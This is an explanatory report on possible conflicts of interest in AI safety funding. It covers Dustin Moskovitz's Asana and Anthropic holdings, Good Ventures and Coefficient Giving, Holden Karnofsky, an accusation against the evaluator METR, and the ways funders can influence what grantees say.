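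Moskovitz was Asana's chief executive from October 2010 to July 2025, on a salary of $1 a year. He became chair of the board in December 2019 and kept that post when Dan Rogers replaced him as chief executive. He holds almost three-quarters of the votes, so he can still choose the company's directors.

### Better AI could help Asana or ruin it

Asana sells AI Studio, which lets customers automate steps in their work, and AI Teammates, software agents that take on whole tasks. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, Moskovitz gave an example from Asana itself, whose staff used to spend hundreds of hours sorting customers' feature requests. Now an AI model sorts each request as it arrives and keeps a running count, so product managers can see what customers want most.

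Better models could do more of this work, and customers are already paying for it. MarketBeat's *What Asana (ASAN) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* reports that AI products accounted for about 28% of the growth in Asana's annual recurring subscription revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

Cheaper models would help Asana less. Its gross margin was 88% in the last quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to MarketBeat, so providing its service used only 12% of its revenue. If OpenAI and Anthropic had given Asana their models for free that year, it would have saved $1.4 million, less than 0.2% of its revenue. The price of AI could matter a lot if customers used AI Teammates heavily, since Moskovitz said that the cost of running these agents could vary from 10 cents to $100.

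Better AI also threatens Asana, because most of its income comes from charging customers for each employee who uses the software, and a customer that needs fewer employees will pay less. When the interviewer raised this problem, Moskovitz replied, "I think that's real." Asana had begun to charge for AI by usage instead, but he put this new income in the single-digit millions, at a company with revenue of about $700 million.

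He also worried that AI might make the basic design of existing software obsolete. He expected people to stop formatting presentation slides themselves within two years, and wondered why anyone would then need software built for doing it by hand. A new company could start without the features that older companies have spent years investing in.

Investors have similar fears. Fortune's *Asana was battered by the AI age* (2026) reports that they cut the value of online software companies by more than $1 trillion in February 2026 alone, and that Asana's shares fell from $19 to $5.38 over a year. Moskovitz's paper loss from that fall is nearly $1.8 billion, based on the number of shares he had in March. Asana lost $189 million in its last financial year, so its share price depends heavily on how investors expect AI to affect the company.

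Someone who cared only about Asana's share price could therefore want AI to advance quickly, so that Asana's new products improve, or slowly, so that its customers keep their staff. A critic could explain almost any position on AI with one of these motives, so the Asana holding is poor evidence about why Moskovitz funds what he does, even though the money involved is large.

### His own account of the tension

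The interviewer asked Moskovitz whether Asana's need to adopt AI aggressively conflicted with his funding of AI safety. "Superficially, yes," he said, but he thought going more slowly was the better way to go fast. He expected something bad to happen with AI and thought the reaction would hold back both Asana and the AI developers, which would make caution good for business.

He made the same argument about individual companies. Some replace their customer support staff with a chatbot, find that it works only 60% of the time, and decide that AI is useless. He would rather they start by giving AI the easiest requests and add harder ones as it proves reliable. That way, they might still automate half of the work without being disappointed.

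The argument makes sense, but it is convenient for him, because it means he never has to choose between his company and his cause. The argument depends on an accident frightening customers or governments enough to hurt Asana. The Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 doesn't seem to have frightened Asana's customers. Over the next three months, the share of its largest customers using its AI products rose from 25% to more than 30%. A worse accident might still have the effect he predicted, but without one, Asana could lose sales by going slowly.

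Asana's interest is clearer on data security. Moskovitz complained that the most impressive AI demonstrations have the fewest controls on what the system can access, whereas Asana sells its own AI as secure enough for large companies. Asked whether this could protect Asana from competitors, he said he hoped so. A law requiring such controls in workplace AI would probably help Asana against less careful rivals. But SB 53 and the licensing proposals in Washington targeted companies that develop advanced AI, and Asana mostly buys its models from those companies.

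### How Asana could affect the grants

Open Philanthropy's choice of partner in 2017 is weak evidence against the idea that Moskovitz's investments determined its grants. He told Stratechery that he began investing in AI in 2012 and had invested in Vicarious, an AI company that Open Philanthropy had also considered as a partner. If Open Philanthropy had wanted to help companies he had invested in, Vicarious would have been the more obvious choice. However, he may have sold his shares by then, and a for-profit company may not have wanted a grant.

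Dustin Moskovitz's departure as Asana's chief executive in July 2025 may matter more than any of the company's links with OpenAI. He said that he used to disagree with Open Philanthropy's programme officers, the staff who choose grants, but didn't have time to argue his case. He wanted to leave partly to concentrate on AI. He therefore has more opportunity to influence grants now, and if his interest in Asana affects his judgement, it could affect the grants too. To show that this had happened, a critic would need to find a grant that changed after he intervened, and evidence that the change helped Asana.

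Asana's market value is about $2.2 billion. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). At those prices, less than 0.1% of Anthropic would be worth as much as Moskovitz's entire stake in Asana.

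## The Anthropic shares and what the funder could gain

The Anthropic shares that Moskovitz bought in 2021 are probably worth several times his whole stake in Asana. He and Tuna moved the shares to a nonprofit in early 2025 and no longer own them personally. The couple have no stake in OpenAI, so Anthropic is the frontier developer whose success most clearly affects how much they can give away.

### An early investor with a seat in the room

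Anthropic raised $124 million in its 2021 funding round. Jaan Tallinn, the other long-standing donor to AI safety, led the round, and Moskovitz invested an undisclosed amount. Tuna told Forbes India that it wasn't yet obvious then that AI laboratories would make money, but Moskovitz received shares, which Open Philanthropy did not get for its grant to OpenAI.

He also served as an observer on Anthropic's board, according to a *New York Times* article that *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes. He had no vote, but he could hear about the company's plans before the public did.

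Moskovitz told the newspaper that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He said AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. Shareholders don't usually ask their company to go slower, so this is some evidence that the shares haven't determined his views. The evidence is weak because he loses nothing by saying this unless Anthropic acts on it, and because slowing down along with its competitors would hurt Anthropic less than slowing down alone.

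### The unnamed nonprofit

Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz transferred the shares to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". They had already promised to give away most of their fortune, so the shares might have gone to charity anyway, but the transfer made that promise binding for these shares. The couple may have received a tax deduction, whose size would depend on the type of nonprofit, but it would have been worth less than the shares.

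Mike Levine, now the couple's spokesman, declined to tell the *New York Times* which nonprofit holds the shares. Two months earlier, Moskovitz had written that they were "entirely in our foundation", according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. He probably meant Good Ventures, but the couple use several charitable vehicles, and he may have used "foundation" loosely.

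Good Ventures' latest tax return doesn't show whether it holds Anthropic shares. Protos reports that the return lists hundreds of public stocks but groups private investments into general categories, so Anthropic could be among them. A private foundation must name its large donors on its return and describe any shares they gave. If the couple gave the shares directly to Good Ventures, the return covering early 2025 should show the gift.

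Asana's 2026 notice to shareholders complicates the story slightly, because it gave Moskovitz's minority stake in Anthropic as the reason for disclosing Asana's trade with that company. The notice covers a year that began on 1 February 2025, so he may still have owned the shares for part of it. Asana's lawyers may also have counted shares he controls through a nonprofit.

Who controls the shares depends on where they are held. If Good Ventures holds them, its board decides when to sell and how to vote, and the couple have two of the board's three seats. If they are in a donor-advised fund, the couple can only advise the charity that runs it, though such charities usually follow the advice. The couple have not published the number of shares or any rule about selling them.

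Voting the shares probably matters less than selling them. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors. Dissolving the trust would require approval from all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. A holding of less than 1% would rarely decide such a vote.

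### What the shares are worth

Forbes estimated the holding at $500 million in mid-November 2025. Protos reports that Forbes later put it at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic. At the company's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 0.8% would be worth about $7.7 billion, more than 15 times the earlier estimate.

Most of the gap comes from the rise in Anthropic's value. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $183 billion that September. If Forbes used the September valuation, $500 million was about 0.27% of the company, and the later 0.8% figure was only an upper limit. But 0.8% of $61.5 billion is $492 million, so Forbes may instead have valued a 0.8% holding using the March valuation, from roughly the time of the transfer.

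The next table follows both possibilities up to Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), when it first sold shares on the stock market. The valuation at the IPO price of $83 a share comes from Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, and the valuation at the end of the first day of trading comes from The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026).

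| Date | Value of Anthropic | Holding of 0.27% | Holding of 0.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.17 billion | $0.49 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $0.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $2.6 billion | $7.7 billion |
| IPO price, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $4.1 billion | $12 billion |
| End of first day, November 2026 | $1.75 trillion | $4.8 billion | $14 billion |

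The last row is already out of date. Bourgi reports in *Elon Musk didn’t sell a single share in SpaceX’s record $85.7B IPO* that the shares were again trading just below $83 on 26 November. That makes $4 billion to $12 billion a reasonable range, which fits the *New York Times*'s description of the stake as worth billions.

Both ends of the range could be too high. Companies issue new shares when they raise money, so an early investor who doesn't buy more ends up with a smaller percentage. Anthropic sold 980 million shares in the IPO, of about 18 billion in total. If nearly all the shares sold were new, a 0.8% holding before the IPO became about 0.76% afterwards.

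The total of 18 billion shares also includes options and restricted shares that staff may receive later. Without them, Anthropic was worth about $1.27 trillion at the end of the first day. If Forbes meant 0.8% of the shares excluding those options and restricted shares, the stake would be worth about $8.7 billion at $83 a share. The low estimate is uncertain too, because some reports in November 2025 already valued Anthropic at about $350 billion. If Forbes used that figure, the holding would be about half the table's 0.27%.

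### Why a foundation can still gain

Moskovitz's assurance that the shares bring "no personal benefit" is probably true in the ordinary sense. American law forbids charities from enriching the people who control them, so the couple can't spend the proceeds on themselves. But the shares can still increase the money they have to give away, and philanthropy is Tuna's full-time work and increasingly Moskovitz's.

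That institutional gain could be large. According to Forbes India, Moskovitz and Good Ventures together had about $21 billion in late 2025. If that total excludes the Anthropic shares, the shares make up about a sixth to a third of the combined amount. On the low estimate, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost the nonprofit at least $400 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to AI in 2025.

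A conscientious philanthropist might find this harder to ignore than a chance of private profit. Someone who would be ashamed to soften their view of a law for personal gain might be less ashamed if the law would cost a malaria programme $400 million, because they could tell themselves they were weighing one good cause against another.

Coefficient Giving is already planning for more money. In August 2026, it announced its largest grant ever, with $212 million from Good Ventures for the Against Malaria Foundation (Coefficient Giving, 2026). In November, it promised another $3.5 billion to GiveWell's recommended charities, and Reid wrote that Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving were spending faster because they expected significant increases in funding from Good Ventures and other donors. Anthropic's rise could explain part of the expected increase from Good Ventures, but so could Moskovitz's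 other wealth.

It's less clear which AI policies would raise the value of the shares. Tuna compares AI to nuclear power, which she says the United States regulated almost out of existence after early accidents. She thinks more thoughtful rules at the start could have prevented the accidents and left more room for innovation. If she's right about AI, moderate regulation now could help a long-term shareholder in Anthropic. But a long halt to training new models could cost Anthropic revenue that investors already expect. The couple therefore has a financial reason to prefer some safety rules over others, rather than to oppose all regulation.

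### The malaria pledge

Coefficient Giving sometimes supports AI safety or biosecurity work at for-profit companies by investing in them. In October 2026 it adopted a stricter approach to its own investments. Against Malaria Foundation announced that Coefficient Giving would, as standard practice, give the foundation any equity from these investments. By default, neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures will keep a financial interest in the companies Coefficient Giving funds, so that its AI policy work stays "credibly independent".

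The pledge applies only to equity that Coefficient Giving receives from now on, so it doesn't cover the Anthropic shares, which Moskovitz bought himself five years earlier. But Coefficient Giving's reason for the pledge also applies to those shares. If putting shares in a charitable foundation were enough to remove a conflict of interest, Good Ventures could safely keep the new equity. By the standard that Coefficient Giving now applies to itself, the 2025 transfer did not remove the conflict unless the couple gave up control of the nonprofit.

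Even the new standard leaves Coefficient Giving with some financial interest in the shares. It has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for 15 years. If the charity received $200 million from these shares, Coefficient Giving could reduce its own grants by the same amount and spend the money elsewhere. It would gain almost as much as if it had kept the shares. A promise not to reduce its other malaria grants would remove most of that gain.

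### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky has a closer financial connection to Anthropic than Moskovitz does. He works there on the responsible scaling policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models become more capable, and he led the development of the version announced in February 2026, according to Transformer. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.

Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president and chairs its board. NPR puts each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion. Bourgi reports that she has sold shares worth about $280 million. She has pledged to give away 80% of her equity, but the remaining 20% would be worth about $4 billion. Their household therefore stands to gain personally from Anthropic's success, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna say they themselves do not.

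Karnofsky isn't on either of Coefficient Giving's two boards, according to its own list of directors, so he has no vote there. Some accounts still list him as a board member. His conflict of interest was strongest between Anthropic's founding in 2021 and his departure from Open Philanthropy in 2024, when he helped lead the biggest private funder of AI safety while his wife was building an AI company. During that period Open Philanthropy no longer published its staff's relationships by default, so outsiders can't easily tell which decisions he stayed out of.

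Any influence Karnofsky has on grants now would have to come through former colleagues, such as Berger, who once ran Open Philanthropy with him. Coefficient Giving's conflict-of-interest policy covers a grant investigator who is close friends with Karnofsky, but it can't require Karnofsky to recuse himself, because he no longer works there.

Karnofsky has also argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. According to Transformer, critics see this as motivated reasoning, since it suits an employee of a fast-growing AI company. It may suit him, but people with no shares in any AI company also prefer safety measures that companies will adopt. His earlier writing is a better test of the criticism than his current job, because it would show whether he held this view before Anthropic existed.

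### The accusation against METR

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, accused METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Anthropic's outside safety evaluator, of having a conflict of interest and called for a congressional investigation. METR is a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. That month Anthropic announced an eight-week agreement to give METR access to its staff and internal transcripts.

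Bass claimed in his post that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which fund METR, and that METR then reviews Anthropic favourably. He added that the same money pays for alarming journalism about AI through the Tarbell Center, and that this journalism also raises Anthropic's value. The post had nearly five million views when Protos reported on it, and Protos did not assess whether his claims were true.

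The table separates the links in his argument about METR.

| Claimed link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz invested in Anthropic | Public statements by him and Tuna | Documented |
| A nonprofit now has the shares | The couple's account, without the nonprofit's name | Documented, but only by the couple |
| That nonprofit is Good Ventures | Moskovitz's words "our foundation" | Inferred |
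| The shares have paid for grants | No published sale or payment | Inferred |
| Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving funds METR | Bass's claim, with no grant cited by Protos | Unconfirmed |
| METR evaluates Anthropic | The eight-week agreement | Documented |
| The money makes METR's findings kinder | No example of a changed finding | Inferred |

The link between the funder and METR should be the easiest to check. Protos cites Coefficient Giving's public database for the total of its grants to Tarbell, but cites no grant to METR. One may still exist, and if it does, a reader could ask how much of METR's budget it covered.

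METR had announced $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months. Protos doubles this to get an annual rate of $142 million, but a commitment can cover several years, so METR may receive much less than that each year. Protos doesn't name the donors.

Bass's main charge was that the shares help fund the foundation's work. Moskovitz replied that they are in a foundation and bring him no personal benefit, which doesn't answer the charge because both claims can be true. Berger's correction, that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving, is more useful because it rules out the most direct route for the money. But if Good Ventures has the shares, they belong to the foundation that pays for most of the grants Coefficient Giving recommends.

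METR's published conflict policy addresses a different part of the charge. METR takes no money from Anthropic or any other AI company, and it has never accepted payment for an assessment that names a company. The policy also says METR "strives to be supported by broad and independent funders". That is an aim, and it doesn't show how much METR depends on its largest donor. AI companies do give METR substantial free use of their models for testing. They can also refuse it access to staff and documents, which may give them more leverage over METR than a distant shareholder has.

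It's also unclear whether any Anthropic money could have reached METR by September. The company had not yet listed on the stock market, and nobody has published evidence that the nonprofit had sold its shares. Good Ventures had billions of dollars in other assets to spend. Bass could reasonably answer that the shares could increase today's grants before anyone sells them, because a foundation expecting a large gain can spend its existing money sooner. Reid explained the malaria commitments in roughly this way.

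The possible motive is large enough to take seriously. At the May valuation, a report that raised Anthropic's value by 1% would have added up to $77 million to the holding, more than all of METR's new commitments. But that possible gain only gives someone a reason to want a favourable report, and Bass would need to show that METR changed a report.

METR's recent findings are not obviously favourable to Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times reported in November that METR had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. The newspaper thought this supported the concerns of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over its safety practices. An investor might welcome the same finding, because faster development could mean better products.

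Bass thinks that reassuring reviews and alarming stories both raise Anthropic's value, so his theory is hard to test against METR's conclusions. Comparing METR's drafts with its published reports, or its treatment of Anthropic with its treatment of OpenAI on the same questions, would be more informative.

Alarm about AI doesn't always help Anthropic, either. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a statement against Anthropic that Nobel and Turing Prize winners signed before the company's IPO. The next week, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported a bitter split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. Criticism of Anthropic in the week of its IPO suggests that the movement's warnings aren't meant to raise the share price.

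### Safety grants and the share price

The shares held by Anthropic's founders and staff may soon matter more to AI safety groups than Moskovitz's do. Bourgi reports that each founder offered about 1.4% of their holdings in the IPO. This implies that each had about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.3% of the company, less than the 1.8% that *Forbes* estimated earlier in 2026. At $83 a share, the founders' 80% pledges are worth about $110 billion, compared with $150 billion using the *Forbes* percentage.

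NPR reports that Anthropic's 5,300 employees together hold about $232 billion in equity, and the Associated Press reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. Much of this may never reach AI safety groups, because the founders could give most of their money to medicine or poverty relief, and some employees may give nothing.

The amounts also change quickly. Anthropic's shares fell by nearly 16% in the three trading days after their debut, which took a little over $20 billion off the value of the founders' pledges, more than twice what Coefficient Giving has given away in its history. The founders can't yet sell most of their shares, and The National reports that Anthropic will release restricted shares in stages around its first earnings reports. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the stock.

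Coefficient Giving is preparing for the money anyway. Budiman (2026), in *Request for Proposals*, wrote that Coefficient Giving was increasing its giving mainly to prepare for billions of dollars in new philanthropic capital. Her announcement concerned global health, where the funder wants to build organisations that can spend the money well when it arrives. If the shares collapsed, AI safety groups that had expanded for the same reason would have staff and leases to pay for but fewer donors.

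TNW argues that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for scrutinising AI companies just when the need for scrutiny grew. That would be true if the fall followed a serious accident. If the shares fell because AI had stopped improving, the world might need less of this work, and a smaller budget would do less harm. Good Ventures also holds hundreds of public stocks, which would soften the loss for its grantees, though many American stocks now depend on AI too.

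The expected donations matter even while the share price is high. Legal experts told NPR that delaying the release of a risky model could hurt Anthropic's share price. A safety group that persuaded Anthropic to wait six months might therefore reduce the gifts it hoped to receive from Anthropic's staff. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School warned that founders and employees could act together to neutralise the Long-Term Benefit Trust in a dispute over safety. Some of those founders and employees may also be deciding which safety groups to fund.

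Karnofsky has written that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" for groups that might review the company. Anthropic's scaling policy requires such reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. If that rule covers only ownership stakes in Anthropic and payments from it, a reviewer could satisfy it while depending on donations from Anthropic's employees.

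## How a funder can change what its grantees say

Money can affect what the public hears in four ways. A funder can choose grantees that already agree with it, attach conditions to its grants, or set the agenda by paying for work on some questions and not others. Groups may also anticipate what a funder wants. For example, a safety group that hopes for donations from Anthropic's staff may soften a report about the company without being asked. Critics who look only for written demands will miss most of this influence.

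### Choosing whom to fund

When a funder selects which groups to support, the groups it dislikes stay small, even if nobody changes their mind. After a few years, a newcomer might think nearly everyone in the field agrees with the funder.

Evidence of a funder's influence would appear in the budgets of advocacy groups. A critic of the donations expected from Anthropic's staff has predicted that, over five years, groups that call for binding limits on AI developers will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. But a group can also stay small because its work is poor or its plan is unrealistic, and a funder with no stake in AI would also turn it down for those reasons.

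Groups that campaign for a pause in AI development are a good place to look for a financial motive, because a long pause would probably cost Anthropic far more than a law on safety reports. Holly Elmore founded and runs one of them, PauseAI US, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). She wrote in an online discussion that Open Philanthropy had given her "the runaround" because it wanted Anthropic to win, but she gave no details of what its staff had told her.

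Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, answered complaints about refusals in general. He wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, and that most outsiders' guesses about its reasons were wrong. Its staff might like a proposal but think another funder suited it better, or have other priorities that quarter. These reasons would fit almost any refusal, so we can't learn much from them about Elmore's.

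Muehlhauser's views on tactics suggest a more specific explanation. He thought AI companies were creating enormous risks and needed substantial regulation. If people expected superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to kill everyone, he wanted them to say so "loudly and repeatedly". But he also thought most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips, had come from dozens of people working behind the scenes. A grantmaker who believes that might rank a protest group low even if he would be delighted to see Anthropic slow down. We'd need to know how Open Philanthropy treated a quiet think tank that recommended a pause, or a protest group with milder demands, to tell whether it had a low opinion of protest or wanted to protect Anthropic.

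PauseAI US kept speaking out after the refusal. Elmore said it had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes much of Jaan Tallinn's giving. She thought her group was probably healthier than charities that got all their money from Open Philanthropy and its closest allies. PauseAI US may still be smaller than it would have been with a large grant.

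Another group that wanted strict rules, the Center for AI Policy in Washington, lost all its funding. Some people thought hostile press articles had scared donors away. A defender of the group thought one person close to it had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that funders had read too much into this. Neither explanation involves anyone's shareholdings. The defender also complained that funders in this field seem to have no formal criteria for grants. If that is right, a rejected applicant can't easily tell whether a funder disliked her work or her opinions.

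Open Philanthropy has confirmed one case of selection by viewpoint. Muehlhauser wrote that Good Ventures had told his team it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, that his team recommended such work to other donors, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, disagreed because he thought Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do this work. He also thought Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged founders from working with the political right.

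In October 2025 Berger said Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre proposals, case by case. By then Republicans controlled Washington and David Sacks was attacking AI safety's donors, so the earlier reluctance had probably left the field with fewer conservative voices when it most needed them. But Good Ventures had avoided conservative views, which have no obvious connection with the price of Anthropic's shares.

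### Conditions

A funder can also write its wishes into the grant agreement. These agreements usually specify what the money is for, when the grantee must report and what happens to unspent funds. A grantee that breaks the terms may have to return the money. A funder that wanted a particular opinion in exchange for a grant might put the demand in the agreement or an email, or make it by phone, where only the people on the call would know of it.

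American tax law discourages private foundations from asking grantees to lobby. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code imposes a 20% tax on money that a private foundation such as Good Ventures spends on lobbying, including grants it earmarks for lobbying. The foundation can still give general support to a public charity that lobbies, as long as they have no written or oral agreement that the money will pay for lobbying. The charity has its own limits. Under the formula many charities choose, it can use up to 20% of its first $500,000 in spending for lobbying and a smaller share of anything above that, up to a total of $1 million a year.

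Good Ventures would owe tax if it required a charity to spend its grant campaigning for an AI bill. But it could forbid the charity to spend the grant on lobbying, as many foundations do. A charity with other donors could still lobby with their money, while one funded only by Good Ventures could not lobby at all.

The law leaves much more room for research. A think tank can publish a full and fair analysis that supports a licensing bill without this counting as lobbying, as long as the paper doesn't urge readers to contact their representatives. The lobbying rules also don't stop a foundation from requiring a grantee to hold some general opinion about AI. The Coefficient Giving Action Fund can pay for lobbying directly, so if any grant agreements contain demands about AI bills, they are more likely to be the Action Fund's than Good Ventures'.

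No AI safety grantee appears to have reported publicly that Open Philanthropy demanded a change in its position on AI policy. Current grantees have an obvious reason to keep quiet about a demand like that. Habryka has less reason, because he had already lost his grants and has said he thinks the funder's work as a whole is bad for the world. But his written complaints are about which activities Open Philanthropy would support.

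Habryka had asked Open Philanthropy to help pay for Lightspeed Grants, a project meant to let more donors fund important causes. After six months of delays, he says, its staff told him they would fund only Lightcone's work on LessWrong. He also says that staff and people close to them had discouraged him from working on Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which were alternatives to Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder. Habryka admitted it was "not a crazy decision" to leave these projects to Tallinn. Moskovitz replied that he was sorry to hear this and also wanted more donors in the field.

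Good Ventures later went further, according to Habryka. In *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us*, Pollock quotes him as saying that Open Philanthropy couldn't use Good Ventures' money for projects involved in almost any "rationality community building". The rationality community is the social circle around LessWrong, whose members try to reason more carefully and often worry about AI. The rule applied even if this work was only a fraction of what a group did. Such a rule can work much like an unwritten condition, because a group that wants the money has to stop the work even if another donor pays for it.

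### Anticipation

Suppose a researcher writing a report critical of an AI company remembers who pays her salary and cuts a paragraph. Nobody asked her to, and she may tell herself the paragraph was weak anyway. Evidence of the funder's influence would have to come from her drafts, from differences between what she tells friends and what she publishes, or from what she says after she leaves the job.

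Habryka's main complaint is about guesses of this kind. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode hosted by Van Nostrand and Telleen-Lawton, he is reported as saying that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this greatly restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. In his account, projects had to be obviously low-risk, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. People who don't know exactly what a funder will accept tend to avoid anything it might reject. The hosts, who interviewed Habryka for the episode, warn that it is one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to take part but sent a written response, which they read out at the end.

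Good Ventures gave a different reason when it announced in 2024 that it was leaving a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its annual grants and less than 10% of any one programme. It said that each new area took up its leaders' time and energy, that it had spread itself too thin, and that it wanted to concentrate on work its leaders believed in more strongly. The announcement didn't name the areas, but outsiders soon identified wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp, and digital minds (the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). Good Ventures said it had made the decision itself, without Open Philanthropy's staff.

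Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics in the online discussion of *An update from Good Ventures*. (He later deleted his account, so his comments no longer show his name, but the replies make clear which are his.) He wrote that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, that money was no longer the scarcest thing he had to give, and that each unusual grant also used up energy, attention and political influence. His examples included anxiety about retribution for his and Tuna's work in national politics, and insect welfare, which he had thought about for a long time without being convinced. He said he would rather have someone who believed in it take over.

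He did accept that appearances mattered. He worried that research on digital minds would make people think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He wrote that he was not against the research and hoped another donor would pay for it. Habryka replied that such unusual work had attracted donors like Tallinn and Buterin to the field, so AI safety might lose both money and talent by dropping it.

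Others have questioned Habryka's emphasis on reputation. One commenter discussing *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* thought it left out Moskovitz's sense of moral responsibility for what he funds. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had objected to particular misreadings but had confirmed the broad picture. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, who admitted knowing little of the background, thought Moskovitz mainly had moral objections to views and behaviour in Habryka's circle. A nervous applicant would avoid the same people whichever reading is right, but none of these readings involves a wish to protect AI companies.

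Moskovitz probably made applicants guess more about what he dislikes by refusing to go through specific decisions. He wrote that "additional information is used as additional attack surface area", meaning that critics on the forum would argue over every detail. His refusal is understandable, but a cautious applicant with so little information may avoid subjects that he would have been happy to fund.

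When Habryka described how people at Open Philanthropy felt, Moskovitz accepted that his decisions were having "a chilling effect". He said he hadn't intended it and would try to reduce it. Donors rarely concede this much, but he was relying on Habryka's reading of the staff, so his concession isn't independent evidence of the effect.

A funder's own staff can start to anticipate the donor's objections. Berger wrote that his colleagues would set a higher bar for proposals that might use up Good Ventures' limited attention. Moskovitz wrote that he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough. A programme officer who knows this may drop a proposal without sending it to him, and the applicant will never learn whether he would have approved it. Habryka also thought that the need to stay on good terms with Good Ventures would distort the staff's estimates of how much good such projects do.

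The accusation depends mainly on whether grantees hold back from criticising AI companies. Habryka's best guess was that publicly criticising Moskovitz or Good Ventures could hurt a group's chances of funding, while criticising Open Philanthropy was much safer. Muehlhauser said that several grantees regularly criticised leading AI companies and that many also disagreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk. He also said that criticism of the companies was too rare, so grantees who wanted to please him had reason to criticise OpenAI and Anthropic more often.

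One of his colleagues collected the examples of such criticism that were easy to find. They can show that some grantees felt free to speak, but not how many kept quiet.

The withdrawals also affected groups that had offended no one. A contributor to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift* reported that Good Ventures had supported much of the work of Rethink Priorities, a research group, over the previous 18 months. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, promised to sustain the group's insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. The contributor tentatively estimated that the group had also lost significant funding for research on digital minds.

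Other researchers could see from this how quickly money for a subject can disappear. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds, a little over a year after it had ruled this out. But researchers who had changed fields in the meantime might not come back, and those choosing a first topic might still prefer a subject the donor had never dropped.

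### Setting the agenda

Muehlhauser wrote, to correct a misconception, that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies and that most of their funding went to developing talent and producing basic knowledge. This counts against the idea that the funder dictates policy. But a funder sets an agenda by paying for people and knowledge. If there are 50 paid posts for studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon and two for studying AI in welfare offices, more good researchers will end up studying weapons and seeing them as the important question, even if they disagree about everything else.

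The Horizon fellowships placed fellows in Congress, and critics complained mainly that the fellows would draw attention away from present harms. This could happen without influence in the sense used here, because a researcher can take a job without changing her opinion. To detect an effect, we could count how often a newsroom or congressional office deals with a subject before and after a funded person arrives, and compare the change with that in similar newsrooms or offices without a funded person.

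Journalism is the most visible example. Coefficient Giving supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which trains reporters and helps pay for them to work in newsrooms. It has also made a grant to The Argument, a liberal opinion magazine that started in 2025. Publications with such donors usually protect themselves with an editorial firewall, rules that keep donors from choosing stories, reading drafts or asking for changes. Reporters placed in established newsrooms have further protection because editors who don't work for the funder decide what to print.

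Firewalls work well against funders who attach conditions to their grants. They do less to stop reporters from anticipating what a funder wants, since reporters still know who pays them. They also don't stop a funder from setting the agenda, because the donor has already paid for an AI reporter, who will write mostly about AI even with complete freedom. A newspaper that could afford only one extra reporter might otherwise have hired someone to cover housing.

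Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, reported the criticism of Karnofsky's reasoning and the restriction on Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action. A publication afraid of upsetting people close to its funder would probably have left these stories out. But they are about AI policy, so we would also expect them if the money mainly affects which subjects get covered.

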